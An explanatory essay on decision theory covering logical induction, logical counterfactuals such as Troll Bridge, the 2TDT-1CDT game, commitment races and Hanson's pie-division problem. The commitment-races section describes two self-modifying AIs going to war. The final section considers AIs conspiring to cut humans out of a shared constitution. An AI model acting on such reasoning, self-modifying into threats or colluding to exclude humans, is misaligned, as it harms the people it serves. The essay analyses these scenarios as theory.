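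For example, each sentence in a list might state that a certain digit of pi is a 7, with the positions growing so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If it kept falling to 8 cents instead, a trader could buy each time. About one share in ten would pay $1, so the trader would make 2 cents a share on average, forever. Once the theorem-prover determines a particular digit, the price of that digit's sentence moves to $0 or $1.

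The reasoner also learns to predict what programs will output, which a decision theorist needs. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. By day n, the reasoner will be nearly certain that the program's output on input n is one of the three, perhaps long before anyone could run it. In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their procedure to satisfy two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow.

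These guarantees apply only in the long run. A trader that makes a million dollars and then stops has not exploited the market, because its gains were finite. You could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the criterion would still hold. The theorems give no usable estimate of how long the reasoner will take to learn a given pattern. The procedure is also extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". An agent that has to decide today about one unfamiliar opponent has no assurance that today's price is accurate. Still, this is a formal theory of logical uncertainty, which Yudkowsky did not have in 2009.

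### What would follow if you chose otherwise

Besides assigning probabilities to the answers a computation might return, a decision theory has to determine what would follow if the computation returned a different answer from the one it does. This is a logical counterfactual, and it is hard to make sense of because a fixed computation can return only one answer. Conditional probability isn't enough, as an example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows. An agent is almost certain to take an inferior act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had scrambled its circuits. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent has probably been damaged, so the best act looks terrible.

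Drescher raised the problem in August 2009 with an agent whose possible acts are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent works out that one act is worth 7. It then considers the act worth 6 and reasons: "I always choose the best act. If I chose this one, it would have to be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but it contradicts the act's known value of 6.

Yudkowsky answered in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that when a TDT agent sets the node for its own output, it cuts the node off from everything upstream and recalculates only what lies downstream. It draws no conclusion about why it would have made that choice, so it never infers that the act must be the best one. Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the mistake. His broader point was that an agent imagining a different choice has to drop some of the facts it knows, and that dropping different facts produces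 different decision theories.

Cutting a node out of a graph requires the right graph, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that it would be difficult to exhibit an algorithm for finding it. An agent could instead try to prove what its world would be like given each act, but in formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false.

In the 5-and-10 problem, a program that knows its own code can take either $5 or $10, and it may end up taking the $5. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", then acts on the first one it proves. Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". Suppose that S is provable, and that the search would reach its proof before any proof of the sensible alternative. The program then takes the five and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also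 true, because the program doesn't take the ten and the "if" clause is therefore false. So if S is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, and the program takes the $5 without having proved anything false.

A different search order fixes this case. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that starts with the best outcome and looks for any policy that provably leads to it. Here it would start with $10, find the easy proof that taking the ten yields $10, and take the ten. If such an agent proved that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome, and so would choose it. The agent therefore never finds such a proof if arithmetic is consistent. But this protection applies only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Given a program that always outputs "Low", the same method can prove that the program never outputs "Medium",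 conclude that "Medium" would lead to the best outcome, and recommend it over "High". The method also needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can have.

In 2019 the researcher Abram Demski described a harder case called Troll Bridge. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, loses 10 if the bridge blows up as it crosses, and gets 0 if it stays put. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing will gain it 10. Its axioms are in fact consistent, so crossing looks safe.

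Suppose, though, that the agent can prove "if I cross, I lose 10". If it crosses, it must also have a proof of "if I cross, I gain 10". Together the two proofs imply that it doesn't cross. But it does cross, and this is also provable from its axioms, so the axioms are inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. The agent has shown that "if I cross, I lose 10" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so the agent doesn't cross.

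Löb's theorem, which allowed the FairBots to cooperate, here leads the agent to avoid a safe bridge. Changing the search order doesn't help. The agent treats its own crossing as evidence that arithmetic is inconsistent, much as an EDT agent treats chewing gum as evidence that it has the gene. Its conclusion is technically true, because the agent never crosses, but it doesn't describe what would happen if the agent did.

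TDT, UDT and FDT all need an answer to that question. TDT and FDT set the output of the agent's decision procedure, and must then work out which other computations would change with it. This is easy for an exact copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein ask about a copy written in another programming language, an opponent that does what you do 80% of the time, and an agent that relies on a rough model of you. Dai's UDT leaves all of these cases to the mathematical intuition. Garrabrant and colleagues call the case of questions about impossible situations "interesting but unclear" in their own theory. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals exists, or even that the question is meaningful.

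## Who moves first, and how a majority divides a pie

Even with a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, an agent would have to deal with others who want a different outcome. It could work out how they would respond to each of its choices, but they could do the same to it, and each would prefer that the others adapt. Yudkowsky's question about who moves first concerns this conflict, and so, less obviously, does his problem about dividing a pie.

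### A game that rewards the CDT player

Dai's game, from the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, has three players. Omega has built two AIs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. One maximizes only paperclips and the other maximizes only staples. You design the third player. Omega shows its AIs your program's source code, then picks two of the three players at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling them whom they are facing. The payoffs are the same as before. Both players get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0.

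Suppose you submit a CDT program, which will defect. Each TDT player is equally likely to face your program or the other TDT player, which will make the same choice as it does. For a TDT player, cooperating is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and defecting is worth 1. The TDT players cooperate, your program defects, and it gets 6. If you submit a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and your program gets 5. So you should submit the CDT program even if you are a TDT agent. If you had to play in person for high enough stakes, you would want to rewrite yourself to defect, and Yudkowsky had counted this kind of wish against CDT.

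Yudkowsky replied that the game was outside the class of problems TDT was meant for, because the TDT players respond to how your program's choice depends on theirs. He suggested that they might resolve to defect whenever you submitted a CDT program. You would then get 1 by submitting one, so you would submit a TDT program and get 5. But if you had resolved to submit the CDT program regardless, the TDT players would do better to drop their threat and settle for 2.5. The outcome depends on which resolution comes first, and Yudkowsky left that question open.

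The puzzle was later named 2TDT-1CDT and extended to a larger population. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists it as an unsolved problem. In the larger version, a fraction c of the population runs CDT, the rest run TDT, and nobody can tell them apart. A TDT agent gets 5 × (1 − c) on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates as long as c is below 80%. A CDT agent then gets 6 × (1 − c) + c, which is always one point more than a cooperating TDT agent gets. In 2009 a commenter had already asked what would keep CDT rare if it arose by mutation. With these payoffs, CDT would spread until it reached 80% of the population, and then the TDT agents would start defecting too and everyone would get 1.

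Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, offered two defences of "logical decision theory" (LDT), his umbrella term for TDT and its successors. One is that a slightly different LDT agent, which didn't see its choice as tied to the others', would do as well as the CDT agent in this tournament and better in Newcomb's problem. The other is that the contest is unfair. Suppose there is a $20 bill in the street, and two days ago Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick it up. An LDT agent leaves the bill alone. A CDT agent takes it and thinks that anyone could have had the same $20. Likewise, an LDT agent that defects in the tournament makes the 98 other LDT agents defect, while the CDT agent can defect without that effect.

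The appeal to unfairness is reasonable up to a point. An LDT agent in the tournament can't get the CDT agent's payoff, because the others would defect if it defected. But Dai had been asking whether someone who isn't yet a TDT agent, and can still choose, should want to become one. The appeal to a slightly different LDT agent is weaker, because such an agent does well only while it is rare. Yudkowsky had explained why in 2009. If every small group reasons that it can get away with defecting, the groups are all reasoning alike and make up one large group. In 2016 he granted that his orphanage example technically refuted the claim that LDT agents get rich in a strictly wider class of fair problems, and that the tournament seemed fairly realistic.

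*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* helps explain why UDT doesn't settle the matter. If all the players have the same utility function, they get the highest expected utility they can when everyone uses UDT, and nobody gains by switching to something else. This result covers copies of one agent that must coordinate, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently.

### Does the weaker reasoner move first?

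Dai agreed that the order of moves in time was the wrong guide, and proposed that the logical order depends on who can simulate whom. Suppose A can simulate B, but B can't simulate A. B can then treat A's choice as a response to its own, while A has to take B's choice as given. B therefore comes first in the logical order, even if A acts earlier in time.

Yudkowsky objected to Dai's proposal using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but if neither swerves they crash. Under the proposal, the weaker reasoner can throw its steering wheel out of the window, and the stronger one, having foreseen this, has to swerve. Yudkowsky thought that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, since it could always leave some unused. Another commenter doubted that this would help, because if a TDT agent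 decides to think less, similar opponents may decide the same, and an opponent that can't simulate the agent may not trust it.

Moving second is sometimes an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, as in a battle, you want to know your opponent's move before you choose your own. If one player takes its move from digits of pi, an opponent who can compute those digits wins every time, and one who can't has no way to respond to the move. So ordering the moves by simulation ability makes sense in rock-paper-scissors, where it rewards the better reasoner, but in Chicken the same rule rewards the worse one.

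Yudkowsky compared the CDT program in Dai's game to a piece of cardboard with "D", for "defect", written on it. The cardboard goes first, because it doesn't respond to anything. But somebody chose to submit it, expecting the TDT players to cooperate anyway, and that choice was a response to them. He called this gap in his theory "the real key issue".

In 2010 Drescher showed that the difficulty also affects Newcomb's problem, in a version called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor relies on a general understanding of how you make decisions and how much computing power you have, rather than on simulating you. You run UDT and can simulate the predictor in full, so you do and learn what it predicted. Since you are now certain of the prediction, it looks the same whichever choice you consider, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty,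 so you get $1,000. If you had been unable to run the simulation, you could have taken one box and got $1,000,000.

In 2017, Abram Demski proposed fixing this by having the agent choose a policy after only a little thought, before it can work out the prediction. The policy then determines how the agent uses whatever it learns by thinking longer. The agent gets the million if it chooses its policy early enough, but it may choose badly if it chooses too early, and the theory doesn't determine the right moment. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* raises a related worry about games. Many games have several equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and a UDT agent is "going in blind", with little ability to tell which equilibrium it is in.

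### Commitment races

If an agent gains by choosing before it knows too much, several such agents may all hurry to choose. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that judge acts only by their consequences and don't care who set up the incentives they face. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they will usually give in to credible threats themselves. Whichever of them commits first can therefore control the others. An agent is first in this sense if it commits before it learns, or works out, what the other has committed to, regardless of which acted earlier by the clock.

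Kokotajlo worried most about commitments made in ignorance of each other. In his example, two AIs each modify themselves to punish bullies, but they judge fairness differently. The first counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

The Nash solution, a standard formula for a fair bargain, maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard formula, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the two AIs have $10 to divide, and the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $6.67 and the second $3.33, which is two thirds of each one's maximum. If each AI insists on the formula that favours it, their demands add up to $11.67.

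Yudkowsky replied in the comments that only agents who act like idiots when they meet a committed opponent get into such races. If an agent thinks $5 each is fair and its opponent demands $6 of the $10, threatening to leave them both with nothing, the agent should agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. At 83%, the opponent gets 0.83 × $6 = $4.98 on average, less than the $5 it could have had by asking for a fair share. Committing earlier doesn't help the opponent, because the agent responds to the size of the demand and not to its timing. For any demand of d dollars above $5, the agent agrees with a probability just under 5/d.

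You get 0.83 × $4 = $3.32 on average, less than the $4 you could have had by giving in. But this is much better than always refusing if the two of you honestly disagree about what is fair. In the example of the two formulas, the second AI would accept the demand for $6.67 with a probability just under 75%.

The rule requires you to know what is fair, and it deters only opponents who adjust their demands to your policy. Another commenter pointed out that an opponent may have committed to its demand long ago, when that was a reasonable bet because most agents seemed likely to give in, and can't back down now. Dai said he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he couldn't solve, and said he had only been describing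 properties a solution would need.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, argued in a comment on Dai's 2023 post that no theory could do best against everyone. Suppose some ideal theory gave a unique outcome for every game. Two agents using it in Chicken would be in identical positions and would have to share the advantage, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. But any sensible driver swerves to avoid a rock, so a rock always wins against such an agent and does better than the agent's twin would. An agent could decide to crash into anything that had turned itself into a rock in order to beat it, but then it would have to know how the rock got there, which is the same difficulty as with the cardboard.

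In February 2024 the researcher Martín Soto argued that updatelessness, or choosing a policy by the probabilities held before any observation, doesn't end these races. If your choice in Chicken depends on what the other driver does, the other driver can exploit you, but if it doesn't, you may crash. An updateless agent decides between these by its prior probabilities. Suppose winning is worth 10, swerving is worth 0 and crashing is worth −100. Committing to go straight then looks worthwhile to anyone more than about 91% sure that the other will swerve. Two agents who are each 95% sure will both commit and crash. They also can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to ignore, because that decision would depend on what they had learned.

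Yudkowsky answered that he didn't see updatelessness as a fear of information. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it reacts to each fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his own argument didn't depend on agents avoiding information. Somebody still has to decide which facts the agent's choices should depend on, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't show how two agents with incompatible priors can avoid the crash.

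Open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent revises its prior whenever it thinks of a new possibility, has a similar weakness. Kokotajlo pointed out that a bully could make such an agent aware of a threat it had never imagined. The agent would then act as it would have planned to if it had always known about such threats, and that might mean giving in. The proposal's defenders replied that a fully informed agent would do no better.

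*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, from April 2025, argues that agents have no reason to hurry. An agent can think for as long as it likes before it reads the other side's commitments, provided it doesn't use so much computing power that nobody can simulate it. This is a good reason not to commit after three seconds' thought, but two agents can think for a very long time and still disagree about what is fair. Partly for this reason, some researchers now try to make failed bargaining less harmful. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off however the bargaining goes. In Chicken, the drivers might agree to fit padded bumpers and otherwise drive exactly as they would have done. It is hard to ensure that the padding doesn't make them more reckless.

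### Ten selfish agents and a pie

The economist Robin Hanson gave Yudkowsky the pie problem at a meetup. With ten agents voting, any six of them can decide who gets what. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, six agents first agree to take a sixth each. Two of them then offer half the pie to the four who got nothing, and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six members of the new coalition gain. Two of the agents who now have an eighth then join the four who have just lost everything, and these six take a sixth each. With letters for the agents, the shares are:

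| | A, B | C, D, E, F | G, H | I, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coalition | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | 0 | 0 |
| Second coalition | 1/4 each | 0 | 1/8 each | 1/8 each |
| Third coalition | 0 | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | 0 |

The third division has the same form as the first, so the agents can go on like this forever.

No other division would stop them. In any division, the six agents with the smallest shares have an average share no larger than the average for all ten, which is a tenth, so together they hold at most six tenths of the pie. Because six is a majority, they can vote themselves the whole pie, keep what they had, and split the remaining four tenths or more equally. Each of them gains at least a fifteenth of the pie. Even under an equal division, any six agents can raise their shares from a tenth to a sixth.

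Dai pointed out in the comments that game theorists call this a game with an empty core. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition could replace with something better for all its members. He added that nobody seemed to have a really good solution. To get a definite answer, you have to add assumptions about the agents or the rules.

One such assumption is symmetry. If ten agents run the same procedure and nothing distinguishes them, they can't single out six to form a coalition, and the only division they can all arrive at is a tenth each. But agents with names or numbers can use them to break the tie, as Dai's two numbered copies did. An agent choosing a policy before it knows its own number expects a tenth of the pie whether the pie is divided equally or given entirely to six agents picked at random, so it has no reason to prefer the equal division unless it dislikes risk. An ordinary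 selfish agent won't prefer the equal division once it learns that it is one of the six.

Another commenter suggested letting the agents take turns making offers, with some penalty for delay. David Baron and John Ferejohn had published a model of this kind for legislatures in 1989. A member picked at random proposes a division and everyone votes. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise the pie loses a little of its value and a new random member makes a proposal.

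Suppose the ten agents are very patient, so that delay barely reduces the value of a share. If a proposal fails, everyone is back where they started, and by symmetry each can expect a tenth of the pie on average. An agent will therefore vote for any proposal that gives it at least a tenth. The proposer needs five votes besides its own, so it offers a tenth to each of five agents, keeps half the pie and gives the other four nothing. If a share received one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same share now, the proposer can offer the five agents δ/10 each and keep 1 − δ/2, so impatience makes the proposer's share even larger.

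This gives a definite answer, but only because the rules determine who proposes first and make the first successful vote final. Hanson's agents have no such rules, and each would want to be the proposer, which brings back the question of who moves first. The answer also depends on the members ignoring what happened in earlier rounds. Baron and Ferejohn proved that otherwise, five or more sufficiently patient members can sustain any division by punishing anyone who departs from it.

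LessWrong users who later tried to solve the problem have mostly looked for a fair division or a bargaining process. *Unifying Bargaining Notions*, a two-part post from 2022 by the user Diffractor, uses 1963 work by the economist John Harsanyi to connect several standard solutions. One of them is the Shapley value, which gives each agent the average amount it adds when the agents join a group in random order. With the pie, the sixth agent to arrive completes a majority and so adds the whole pie, while the others add nothing. Each agent is sixth in a tenth of the possible orders, so each gets a tenth of the pie. That is a reasonable account of what the agents deserve, but six of them could still vote to take everything.

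In her comments on Dai's 2023 post, Kosoy described a process she calls infra-Bayesian haggling. Each agent begins by demanding the best outcome it could get and gradually lowers its demand. As soon as some coalition can guarantee all its members what they are asking for, it locks in its strategy, and the remaining agents keep haggling. Kosoy noted that with more than two players, rival coalitions may be possible, and which one forms may depend on chance. The result can even be worse for everyone than some other outcome. If ten identical agents haggled over Hanson's pie, their demands would fall together until they reached a sixth of the pie each. Any of 210 coalitions of six could then form, and the other four agents would get nothing. The process ends only because a coalition that has locked in its strategy can't break up, whereas in Hanson's problem two of its members can always leave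 for a better offer.

According to Yudkowsky, Hanson suggested that this problem would keep a constitution governing both humans and AIs in place, because if the AIs conspired to cut the humans out, other conspiracies would overturn their new arrangement, and so on without end. Yudkowsky didn't intend to rely on this. He wanted a formal theory proving that ideal agents would instead shed the old constitution "like used snakeskin".

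None of this work proves either of them right. Because the core is empty, some majority can do better by replacing any arrangement, including the one already in place. Hanson's argument works only if agents turn down a better offer now because they expect others to cut them out later. Such foresight can keep a constitution in place, but by Baron and Ferejohn's result it can also sustain any other division, including one that leaves the humans with nothing.
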